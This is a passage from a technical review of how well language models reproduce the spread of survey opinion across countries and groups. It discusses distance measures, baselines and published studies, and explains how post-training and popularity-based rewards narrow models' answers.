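The model with no information about opinion, which spreads its answers evenly, scores the smallest distance on every measure because opinion in this country happens to be fairly evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same effect in real surveys. In Ziaei's study, too, the lowest W1 (0.52) came from a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers were more spread out than people's (σ_r 1.22).

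### The least error of a single answer

A model that gives everyone the same answer can still get a respectable score. The score depends on which answer it gives and how divided the country is.

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, its error under total variation is the share of people who answered differently, because their answers would have to change to match the model's. The error is therefore smallest when the model gives the most common answer. On whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, that smallest error is 0.53 for Britain and 0.05 for Pakistan. A model that always gave each country's most common answer would seem more than ten times as accurate for Pakistan as for Britain, even though it showed no disagreement in either country.

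If the model always gives the same answer *a*, its error under W1 is the average distance between *a* and people's answers, Σ *p*ᵢ |*i* − *a*|. Raising *a* by one step brings it one step closer to everyone who answered above it and one step further from everyone else. This lowers the error whenever more than half of the respondents are above *a*, so the single answer with the lowest error is the median. In the example, exactly half of the respondents chose 1 or 2, so always answering 2 and always answering 3 give the same error, 0.75.

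The mode and the median can be different answers, especially where opinion is polarised. Suppose the shares are 40, 15, 15 and 30 per cent. Always answering "agree strongly", the mode, gives a W1 of 1.35. Always answering "agree", the median, gives 1.15, although only 15 per cent of people chose it. The mild answer therefore scores better on W1 in a country where most people hold strong views. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a model giving such an answer to a World Values Survey question on religion, for a profile of middle-aged American men. The real answers were spread widely across the scale, with 37 per cent at 10, but the model put 90 per cent of its probability on 5.

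A model can therefore move closer to the survey while its answers show less disagreement. Ziaei trained an openly available chat model, Tulu 3 70B, on answers from the World Values Survey and tested it on questions left out of training. W1 improved from 0.69 to 0.55, but σ_r fell from 0.64 to 0.50, a loss of disagreement that could not be seen from W1 alone.

### Baselines

A W1 of 0.55 means little unless we know what scores a worthless model and a perfect model would get. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment* adds that the choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as representative, so it helps to report more than one baseline.

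Meister and colleagues used an even spread over the options as one baseline. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this baseline into their score:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TV(survey, model) / TV(survey, even spread))

A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In the worked example, the displaced model would score −60 and the unanimous model −140. In practice, the researchers divide by the average for the whole dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would otherwise mean dividing by zero. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of opinions, judgements and choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, though newer models have since overtaken it. Ten models scored below 0.

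The most common answer is a harder baseline to beat when the measure is accuracy, the share of individual respondents whose answer the model guesses correctly. In Ziaei's data, always giving each question's most common answer across the 12 countries is right 52.6 per cent of the time. Of the eleven models tested without extra training, only GPT-4o did better, at 52.8 per cent. Always giving each country's own most common answer is right 63.2 per cent of the time, and none of the sixteen models and trained variants reached that. The 63.2 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because the most common answers come from the same data used for the test. But always giving the most common answer reproduces none of the disagreement within a population, so high accuracy is not evidence that a model represents that population.

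A third comparison is with the gaps between human populations. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 of their demographic groups were closer to overall American opinion than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the general public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

For research across countries, a natural baseline is another country's distribution or the average across all countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used the average. Chile was one of the countries DeepSeek-R1 matched best, even though the prompt had not asked for Chilean answers, but the average human distribution matched Chile more closely than the model did. The same was true for Slovakia and Mongolia. The high score for Chile is therefore poor evidence that the model leans towards Chilean views in particular. When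 a prompt does name Chile, a simulation that matches Chile no better than the world average does has added nothing specific to the country.

Even a perfect model would not get a distance of 0, because every survey is a sample. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) estimated the distance that sampling alone produces by splitting the human respondents to two psychological questionnaires in half and comparing the halves. The W1 between the halves was 0.05 for the first questionnaire and 0.03 for the second. The average W1 between the model and human data, across many model set-ups, was 0.19 and 0.07. On the first questionnaire, 95 per cent of the set-ups fell between 0.04 and 0.36, so the best were as close to the human data as one half of the sample was to the other.

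*UnpredictaBench* corrects for the distance that chance alone would produce. It pools the model's answers with the reference answers, randomly splits the pool into two groups 999 times, and subtracts the average W1 between those groups from the W1 between the original two sets.

### What averages hide

Most papers average their scores over dozens of questions, so opposite results can cancel out. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree and lowered it on the most divisive ones. A single average would show only a moderate gain or loss, depending on the mix of questions. Scores can also vary by topic. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on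 broad social issues but consistently failed to match it on religion.

An average over countries can also hide large differences between them. After Ziaei's training, Tulu 3 70B's σ_r averaged 0.50, but it was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. Accuracy ranked the two countries the other way, at 53.5 per cent for Britain and 60.9 per cent for Nigeria. When most people agree on a question, a model can be accurate by giving nearly everyone the majority answer, without showing the disagreement that exists.

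Averaging σ_r across countries can hide errors. A model with a σ_r of 0.5 in one country and 1.5 in another has a perfect average of 1, even though it is wrong in both. Pooling the countries before calculating the standard deviation can also mislead. The model in the first section that always answered "agree strongly" for Country A and "disagree strongly" for Country B shows no disagreement within either country. But if we pool the two, its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1.43 for the real answers, so σ_r is 1.4 and the model appears to exaggerate disagreement. Ziaei avoids the pooling problem by calculating σ_r separately for each country and question before averaging.

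### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Takes order into account |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the answers would have to change? | Total variation | No |
| How different are the shares, if the answers have no order? | Jensen–Shannon divergence or distance | No |
| By how many steps is the average answer off? | W1, alignment score | Yes |
| Is the centre of opinion in the right place? | Difference between the means | Yes |
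| How evenly are answers spread over the options? | Entropy, collision ratio | No |
| How much do people differ along the scale? | σ_r | Yes |

All of these measures compare one simulated country with its real counterpart, one question at a time. Differences between countries need a separate measure, such as Cultural Divergence Preservation, as do correlations between a person's answers to different questions.

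W1 depends on both the centre and the spread, but separate figures for each are still needed because W1 doesn't show how much each contributes. It is never smaller than the difference between the two means, and it can equal that difference even when the spreads differ. The displaced model's mean is 0.85 too high and its W1 is also 0.85, so the distance doesn't reflect that its standard deviation is about a quarter too small. The even model's mean is off by only 0.05, and most of its W1 of 0.25 comes from answers that are too spread out.

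Shifting a model's answers can correct a displaced mean but not a lack of spread, because identical answers remain identical after the shift. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used language models in place of the participants in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the effect that each experiment was designed to detect, but their distributions of answers frequently differed from the human ones, and the wrong amount of spread was an important part of the difference.

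## Models give one answer where a country is divided

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine language models with American survey respondents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the models, typically gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single answer. Real respondents disagree far more, especially on topics such as gun rights. Later studies have looked for the same pattern in other countries and in newer models.

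### The first evidence, from American surveys

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew polls of American adults. The questions range from guns and privacy to personal relationships. The researchers tested nine models, including four base models and five that had been through post-training. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, first with the question alone and then with a prompt that described a demographic group. They repeated the analysis with the answers in a different order and reached the same conclusions.

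OpenAI's post-trained models matched the public less well than its base models did. The average alignment score with political moderates was 0.792 for the base model davinci and 0.705 for text-davinci-003. With very conservative Americans, the score was 0.772 for davinci and 0.661 for text-davinci-003. Part of this drop may only reflect that base models spread probability more evenly across the answer letters, which scores well against a divided public. The post-trained models' concentration on one answer is harder to explain away. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 per cent.

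To find out whose answer the model was giving, the researchers exaggerated the majority view in each political group and checked whether the model came closer to the exaggerated version than to the real one. They used temperature scaling, which raises every share to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If a group splits 55, 30 and 15 per cent, raising the shares to the fifth power gives about 95, 5 and 0 per cent. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats, even though its output left out the views of Democrats who disagree with most of their party.

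The group whose answers text-davinci-003 matched best varied by topic. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives. Across traits such as income, education and ideology, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on an average of only 57.5 per cent of topics.

Describing a group in the prompt brought most models' answers only a little closer to that group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues tested this for 22 groups on 500 highly contentious questions. For each question, they kept the best result from three prompt styles, which overstates how well the models do. Even so, the groups that the models had represented badly before still fared worse than the others.

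### One model and many countries

Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They had one Anthropic model answer each question as written, then as someone from a named country would, and then in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. They scored the model's similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the probabilities it gave the answer letters and the distribution of that country's answers, averaged over the questions.

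When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When it named China or Russia, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. By these averages, the model could adopt a national point of view on request, but it looked less capable on individual questions.

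One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. With no country in the prompt, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it, with Turkey in between. On this question, the United States would rank as the most similar to the model of the three countries, even though the model gave almost no probability to the answer that two in five Americans chose.

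When answering as someone from Russia, the model almost eliminated the country's most common view on sex between unmarried adults and put a minority view in its place. With no country named in the prompt, the model gave "depends on the situation" 67.3 per cent and "morally unacceptable" 0.8 per cent. When it answered as a Russian, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 per cent and "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5 per cent. Among Russians themselves, about 31 per cent chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 per cent chose "morally acceptable".

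In a written reply to the same question, the model justified its choice by citing Russians' conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. It concluded that most Russians would see such sex as unacceptable. The actual share was nearly twenty percentage points short of a majority. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little text about particular countries, and so learned superficial associations between countries and values.

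The wording of the prompt cannot excuse the model for giving "morally acceptable", the most common answer, a probability of only 0.5 per cent. The prompt is about how *someone* from Russia would answer, and the best guess at one stranger's reply is the most common one, so the wording could excuse a model that put nearly all its probability on "morally acceptable".

### Simulated people who vary too little

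Both studies read probabilities for a whole country or group. Political scientists and companies more often want simulated individuals, and one might expect these to disagree because the prompts describe different people. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), using 7,530 real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey.

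ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo was told to adopt each respondent's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model then rated 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Thirty replies per respondent produced about 3.6 million ratings.

On average, the simulated ratings were close to those in the real survey, but they varied less. Averaging the 30 replies for each respondent would narrow the spread by itself, so the researchers used only the first reply when they calculated uncertainty.

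Too little variation in simulated ratings makes a researcher overconfident. If the ratings had half the standard deviation of real ones, a sample of 250 simulated people would seem as precise as one of 1,000 real people, because the margin of error of an average is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. The simulation would also hide how many people hold strong views. If half the people with a certain profile rate a group at 0 and half rate it at 50, a model that always answers 25 gets the average right, even though none of them gave that rating.

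Bisbee and colleagues also used regression, which estimates how ratings change with each trait when the other traits stay the same. Of the estimates from the simulated data, 48 per cent differed significantly from those in the real survey, and 32 per cent of those had the opposite sign. About 15 per cent of all the estimates would therefore have misled a researcher about the direction of an effect, for example by showing that older people feel warmer towards a group when they feel cooler.

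The results also changed with small differences in wording, and the same prompt gave significantly different answers in April and July 2023. Sensitivity to wording persisted after ChatGPT 3.5. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models' answers on policy issues with Americans' answers and found that the sensitivity was severe. The models also did poorly on subgroups, although advocates of simulated respondents often present subgroup estimates as a strength of the method.

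Models might show more variety in their own words than in multiple-choice answers and ratings. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares written answers from four models and 3,200 human participants. The study covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The nine questions included what it is like to be a woman in America and what the person thinks about immigration. The researchers collected about 100 answers per group from each source. They measured variety in several ways, including the share of distinct words and phrases, the average difference in meaning between answers, and the number of different positions taken. They report that all four models flattened the groups.

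They attribute this to cross-entropy, the formula that scores a model's predictions in training, because it rewards the model for producing the more likely text. That explanation is incomplete. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who give answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the model's probability for it, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

Cross-entropy loss penalises a model for giving a minority answer too little probability. If a population splits 60 to 40, the loss is 0.67 (with natural logarithms) when the model splits its probability the same way, and 1.85 when it puts 99 per cent on the majority answer. A model trained with this loss could still give flat answers if the training text contained little from the minority, or if the software generating its answers always picked the most likely next word.

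Post-training is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as from human feedback, but all four models they tested had been tuned further after learning to predict text, so their experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. The difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 suggests that tuning matters, and Ziaei's twelve-country study compares the stages of training directly.

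Wang and colleagues also tested whether models answer more like a group's members or like outsiders imagining them. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to. The researchers then compared each model's answers with both sets on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, given as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border.

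The proposed reason is that web pages rarely state who wrote them, and when a text does mention an identity, the author is often an outsider. White Americans, for example, seldom mention being White. The same could be true of countries. Non-Russians write much of the English-language text about Russians, which would help explain the answer on sex outside marriage. But nobody in this study answered as a foreigner, so applying this reason to countries is a guess.

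### Newer models in more countries

Recent studies cover more countries, but their scores do not always reflect disagreement. Shankar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models with Pew surveys on religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories. They used the probabilities the models gave to answer letters, in English and in local languages. GPT-4o-mini's alignment score was 0.952 on questions that did not mention religion and about 0.902 on those that did. Gemini's scores were 0.946 and 0.899.

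Shankar and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models consistently fail to represent religious views. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was almost the same on religious and non-religious questions for GPT-4o-mini, and slightly better on religious ones for Gemini. When the researchers split the questions into finer categories, religion was neither model's weakest. GPT-4o-mini scored lower on questions about demographic topics (0.888), and Gemini on the remaining non-religious questions (0.895).

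The results for Taiwan depend heavily on the measure and the questions. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, had an alignment score of 0.95, close to perfect, and a divergence above 0.8, close to the worst possible. Both figures could describe the same questions only if some of those questions had more than a dozen possible answers. More likely, the alignment score covers non-religious questions and the divergence covers religious ones. A reader who saw only the alignment score would think the model represented Taiwan well.

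None of these scores measures spread. A model could lose points on religion because it gives everyone the same answer, is too undecided, or puts the centre of opinion in the wrong place, and each problem would need a different remedy.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* also reports only distances. It uses percentages that the models write out, which tend to be a little too even, so GPT-5's high average score of 0.86 does not contradict the evidence for collapse. On 75 questions repeated across three successive waves of the World Values Survey, the models were closest to the most recent wave. With no country in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 matched American opinion about as well as the average of all countries' answers did. It was closer than that average to opinion in some other rich countries, but further from opinion in most countries, including Egypt, Libya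 and Myanmar.

Two studies that measured disagreement itself confirm that models' answers to World Values Survey questions collapse toward a single option. *Speak vs. Know* found low entropy in the probabilities of answer letters, and Skobelev and colleagues found high collision ratios. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

| Study | Population | Source of the answers | Distance from the survey | Spread |
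|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | United States | Letter probabilities | Yes | Concentration on one answer |
| Durmus and colleagues | Many countries | Letter probabilities | Yes | Single questions only |
| Bisbee and colleagues | United States | Ratings by simulated people | Averages and regressions | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 American identities | Written answers | Insiders against outsiders | Yes |
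| Shankar and colleagues | 12 Asian countries and territories | Letter probabilities | Yes | No |
| *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* | 66 countries and territories | Stated percentages | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 66 countries and territories | Letter probabilities and stated percentages | Yes | Yes |

### Is it the country's own most common answer?

There is good evidence that language models concentrate on one answer, at least in letter probabilities and individual replies. People often summarise this by saying that a model reproduces the modal answer, but the answer it favours is often not the country's most common one, as these examples from Durmus and colleagues show.

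| Question | Prompt | Model's main answer | Survey | Same as the country's most common answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy or a strong economy? | No country | Democracy | 83% of Russians and 41% of Americans chose a strong economy | No for Russia, almost certainly yes for the United States |
| Sex between unmarried adults | No country | Depends on the situation | 42% of Russians chose "acceptable" | No for Russia |
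| Sex between unmarried adults | As someone from Russia | Unacceptable | 42% of Russians chose "acceptable" | No |
| Are most people better off in a free market? | As someone from Turkey | Mostly disagree | A majority in Turkey agreed | Very probably not |
| Should the government be able to stop calls for violent protest? | As someone from Turkey, in English | Yes | 57% in Turkey said yes | Yes |
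| Should the government be able to stop calls for violent protest? | In Turkish, no country | No | 57% in Turkey said yes | No |

With no country in the prompt, the model favoured democracy, free expression and a cautious "it depends". A company might well want its assistant to give such answers, and raters might reward them, so social approval is a plausible explanation. Democracy is the only topic where these figures suggest that the answer was also the majority view in America. When the prompt named a country, two of the three answers matched a common image of the place better than they matched its survey results. Naming Turkey made the free-market answer worse, since the model had mostly agreed with the statement when no country was named.

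Durmus and colleagues chose many of their examples to show where the model goes wrong, so we can't use the table to estimate how often it does. Santurkar and colleagues tested more questions, but they compared average distances and studied political groups within one country. They did find that text-davinci-003 gave the typical answers of liberals and moderates, which may differ from the typical American answer on a contentious topic.

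In *Speak vs. Know*, letter probabilities and stated percentages gave different top answers for a named country on 37 per cent of questions. On those questions, at most one method can have given the country's most common answer, unless two answers tied for first place. Even if both methods were right on all the other questions, their average success rate could not exceed 63 + 37/2, or about 82 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because both methods can give the same wrong answer.

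Results for simulated individuals are consistent with this. In Ziaei's twelve-country study, no model predicted people's answers as well as a rule that always gives each country's most common answer. This does not show how often a model's main answer was wrong, because a model also loses accuracy when it gives different people different answers but predicts poorly who holds which view.

A proper count would compare a model's main answer with the country's most common answer on each question. It would need to separate questions on which the most common answer varies between countries from those on which nearly all countries share it. If most people in Britain, Chile and Japan give the same answer, a model could give it for Britain without having learned anything about British opinion. But on the morality of drinking alcohol, the most common answer is different in Britain, Japan and Pakistan.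 A wrong answer on that question could also show whether the model had given another country's most common answer.

Studies that describe individuals in the prompt need a different comparison, because the most common answer among young women in a Turkish city may not be the most common in Turkey. Chen and colleagues build a suitable baseline by using some of the real respondents to estimate how people with given traits answer each question. They then compare both these estimates and the models' answers with what other respondents said.

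## How post-training narrows the spread of answers

Asking one language model the same questions after each stage of its training can help show which stage narrows its answers, which comparing different models cannot do. Ziaei did this with World Values Survey questions, using Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI made from it through post-training.

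### One model after each stage

The test uses 10,000 pairs, each matching a real respondent from one of twelve countries with one of six questions. The questions cover the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders than women, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether a man beating his wife is justifiable. The last two use a scale from 1 to 10 and the others a scale from 1 to 4. Each prompt contains a profile of about 60 words, and the model has to return the number the person described would choose. One profile describes a 68-year-old Australian man who is Roman Catholic and strongly traditional, trusts strangers, and takes a moderate part in community life.

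The main results use temperature 0, so a model's answers to a question vary only because the profiles do. A σ_r of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's.

Tulu 3's post-training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies to instructions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. In a separate experiment, Ziaei trained the DPO version further on people's answers to 15 other survey questions. The table's last two columns separate the five WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) from the other seven.

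| | Accuracy | W1 | σ_r | σ_r, WEIRD | σ_r, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Tulu 3 DPO version, trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

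Nearly all of the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning, which halved σ_r and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The later stages changed σ_r by 0.05 or less. Meta's post-trained version of the same base model had a σ_r of 0.71, so the narrowing is not specific to the Tulu recipe. Among the ten post-trained models without survey training, σ_r ranged from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

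Training on survey answers made the model more accurate, but part of the gain could come from giving the majority answer more often. The trained model scored 57.9 per cent. Always giving the most common answer to each question across all countries would score 52.6 per cent, and always giving the most common answer within each country would score 63.2 per cent.

### Some countries lose far more than others

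The base model had the same σ_r in both groups of countries, but a large gap opened during supervised fine-tuning. After survey training, σ_r was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the WEIRD countries. It was 0.60 in China, 0.55 in Brazil, 0.33 in Bangladesh, 0.28 in Indonesia, 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. The average size of a model's errors was similar in the two groups, so reporting only errors would have hidden the gap in σ_r.

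Britain's average of 0.87 is somewhat inflated because the World Values Survey's British questionnaire did not include the question about wife-beating, on which the model showed no spread in any other country. Counting that question as zero would lower the average to about 0.73.

All the other post-trained models outside the Qwen family also kept 0.20 to 0.43 less spread in the non-WEIRD countries than in the WEIRD ones. In Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the gap was at most 0.08, and it disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on survey answers. Ziaei suggests that training data contain less text about the countries that lose the most spread, but did not measure this. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the base model was trained on the same text and had no gap.

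The survey-trained Tulu model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in eleven countries when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The average human answer was 3.44 out of 10 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria, and the standard deviation in Kenya was 2.95. GPT-4o's answers to this question also had no spread. Ziaei attributes this uniformity to preference training reinforcing the socially desirable answer. But "never justifiable" was also the most common human answer, given by about 79 per cent of respondents, so the model could have been following either social approval or the majority.

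Without survey training, Qwen 3.5 9B's answers to the same question varied *more* than people's did (σ_r 1.20), and only 18.5 per cent were right. But a low σ_r did little harm on the importance of family, because models that almost always answered "very important" were right about 88 to 90 per cent of the time.

### Random sampling and a second model

At temperature 0 a model gives only its most likely answer, so other answers never appear, even if they have substantial probability. To check whether they did, Ziaei raised the temperature to 1, so that the software sampled answers according to the model's unaltered probabilities. In the survey-trained Tulu model, only 3.7 per cent of answers changed, and σ_r rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The top answer must therefore have held about 96 per cent of the probability on average. In a Qwen model with the same kind of survey training, 7.1 per cent of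 answers changed, and σ_r rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

Both of these models had been through DPO on survey answers. Ziaei did not test the general-purpose Tulu models or temperatures above 1, so the results don't show whether sampling could undo the large drop at the supervised stage. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They sampled free-text answers to survey questions from three general-purpose post-trained models at temperature 1.5. Measured by shared word pairs, the answers were still 8 to 14 times more alike than those of the matching base models.

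Ziaei also tried a method the paper calls prior mixing, in which the survey-trained Tulu model answered for 95 per cent of respondents and Qwen 3.5 9B, without survey training, answered for the other 5 per cent, chosen at random. On the 8,005 pairs not used to choose these proportions, σ_r rose from 0.51 to 0.62, W1 fell from 0.54 to 0.51 and accuracy fell from 58.3 to 57.0 per cent. Nigeria's σ_r rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

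Ziaei concludes that mixing cannot recover the remaining 64 per cent of Nigeria's spread, but this holds only for a mixture with 5 per cent Qwen. When Qwen answered for 20 per cent of respondents on the pairs used to choose the proportions, the overall σ_r was 0.82 and W1 was still lower than for Tulu alone. Ziaei also calls Qwen "unaligned", but it is a post-trained chat model, so mixing in the base model would have been a cleaner test.

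A larger σ_r would not have proved much anyway, because mixing two models that disagree creates spread automatically. Suppose one model, used for 95 per cent of respondents, always answers 1 on the question about wife-beating, and another, used for the other 5 per cent, always answers 10. The standard deviation is then 9 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 1.96, close to the 1.99 found among Nigerians, even though neither model used any information about Nigeria.

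### What a profile can predict

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one answer per profile. The law of total variance, the same split that the first section applied to countries, shows how much. If *Y* is a person's answer and *X* is their profile,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) measures how much the average answer varies between profiles, and E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] measures the average disagreement among people who share a profile. A model that always gave each profile's average answer would reproduce the differences between profiles but none of the disagreement within them.

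Ziaei estimated the size of the two parts from 462,000 survey records by grouping respondents with the same profile, matching age only by decade. A model that always gave the average answer for a profile would have a σ_r of about 0.31. It would be 0.08 for the question on family and 0.47 for the one on homosexuality. Profiles of this kind therefore account for only about a tenth of the variance in people's answers.

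Ziaei treats 0.31 as the minimum a good predictor should reach. The survey-trained model fell below the country's own figure in Nigeria (0.11 against 0.31), Ethiopia (0.16 against 0.38) and Kenya (0.25 against 0.33). In the WEIRD countries, it reached about twice the country's figure. The paper concludes that the model fails to use information in the African profiles.

That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate applies to average answers and the model has to choose a whole number. Suppose every profile in a country splits 60 to 40 or 90 to 10 in favour of the same answer. The most accurate choice is then that answer every time, which gives a σ_r of 0 even though the profiles are informative. Choosing whole numbers can also raise σ_r. If half the profiles split 55 to 45 in favour of answer 2 and the other half 55 to 45 in favour of answer 3, the averages are 2.45 and 2.55. A model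 that gave these averages would have a σ_r of only 0.1, while one that gave each profile's most common answer would have a σ_r of 1. The second model would match the country's overall spread, but only by turning a slight difference between two groups into complete disagreement. The high figures for WEIRD countries may therefore partly reflect exaggerated differences between kinds of people.

The paper's account of the cause also needs correcting. Cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, so it rewards learning the whole distribution of answers. Ziaei writes that a model trained with cross-entropy converges on the average answer for each profile, but that is true of a model that predicts a single number and is trained to minimise squared error. The limit on variance applies to single predictions, including those a model makes at temperature 0. A model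 that had learned the distribution and drew answers from it at random would reproduce the disagreement within profiles as well.

Skobelev and colleagues support this experimentally. They gave their four small models ordinary supervised fine-tuning on survey answers and read the letter probabilities. After about 3,000 examples, the chance that two of a model's answers agreed was typically within 10 per cent of the human figure, for every model and survey. They also prove that the gap between these two chances cannot exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, the amount by which its cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. However, a very small amount of training could widen the gap. One model that started at the human figure rose to 2.2 times that figure before recovering.

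Their models had seen the test questions in training, although the result also held for respondents whose answers the models had not seen. Ziaei used new questions and found that supervised fine-tuning on survey answers lowered the σ_r of Qwen 3.5 9B from 0.73 to 0.68 at temperature 0. The temperature test did not include this model, so its probabilities may have been more spread out than its answers.

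### Why ordinary example replies can narrow answers

If supervised fine-tuning on survey answers can teach a model the right spread, the narrowing in Tulu 3 probably comes more from the training examples than from the method. General-purpose fine-tuning uses replies that suit a helpful assistant, and there is no reason for these to vary as much as people's views within a country.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3, an openly available family of models. Both versions went through the same post-training stages, but with different data. The researchers generated 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and computer code to conversations about values, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version was trained on worked solutions written by two other models. Supervised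 fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 4 per cent. The Instruct version was trained on a wider range of sources. Supervised fine-tuning removed 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 23 per cent. Both versions ended with a little over a third of the base model's diversity.

The Instruct version started from the Think version after its supervised stage, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of training data. Similarity of meaning is also not a direct measure of shared opinion. On a set of conversations about contested values, the Think version's replies became 78 per cent less diverse but still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of opinion or just inconsistency. Still, the results are consistent with the Tulu study's finding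 that a large loss of diversity can occur before any preference training. Reinforcement learning does not always cause such a loss, since models that went straight to it from the base model kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average.

### Rewards that favour the most popular answer

Reinforcement learning can severely narrow the spread of a model's answers when the reward favours popular ones. Ziaei tried to restore the spread in Qwen 3.5 9B by rewarding each sampled answer with the share of people in the same country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. The model's accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent, but σ_r fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

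If the model gives answer *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and a share *p*ᵢ of people chose it, the average reward before division is Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. Suppose the human shares are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that matches them gets an average reward of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, while a model that always gives the most common answer gets 0.40. Dividing both figures by 0.40 does not change which is larger. Moving probability from any other answer to the most common one raises the average reward, so training pushes the model towards giving that answer every time.

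The same problem affects any reward that grades one answer at a time without considering how often the model gives it. Ziaei also tried a reward for matching the individual respondent, with larger penalties for larger errors. This left accuracy and spread almost unchanged. Ziaei attributes this to people with the same profile answering differently, so that the reward gave the model no consistent direction. On average, though, this reward is also highest when the model gives one answer per profile, so longer training might have narrowed the answers too.

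A proper scoring rule avoids the problem because its average value is highest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. One such rule gives a reward of 2*q*ᵢ − Σ *q*ⱼ² when a person's answer is *i*. A model that matches the shares above earns 0.345 on average, and one that always gives the top answer earns 2 × 0.40 − 1 = −0.20. The term Σ *q*ⱼ² is the chance that two of the model's own answers agree, so the rule penalises repetition. Neither of Ziaei's rewards was a proper scoring rule.

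### How preference training enlarges a majority

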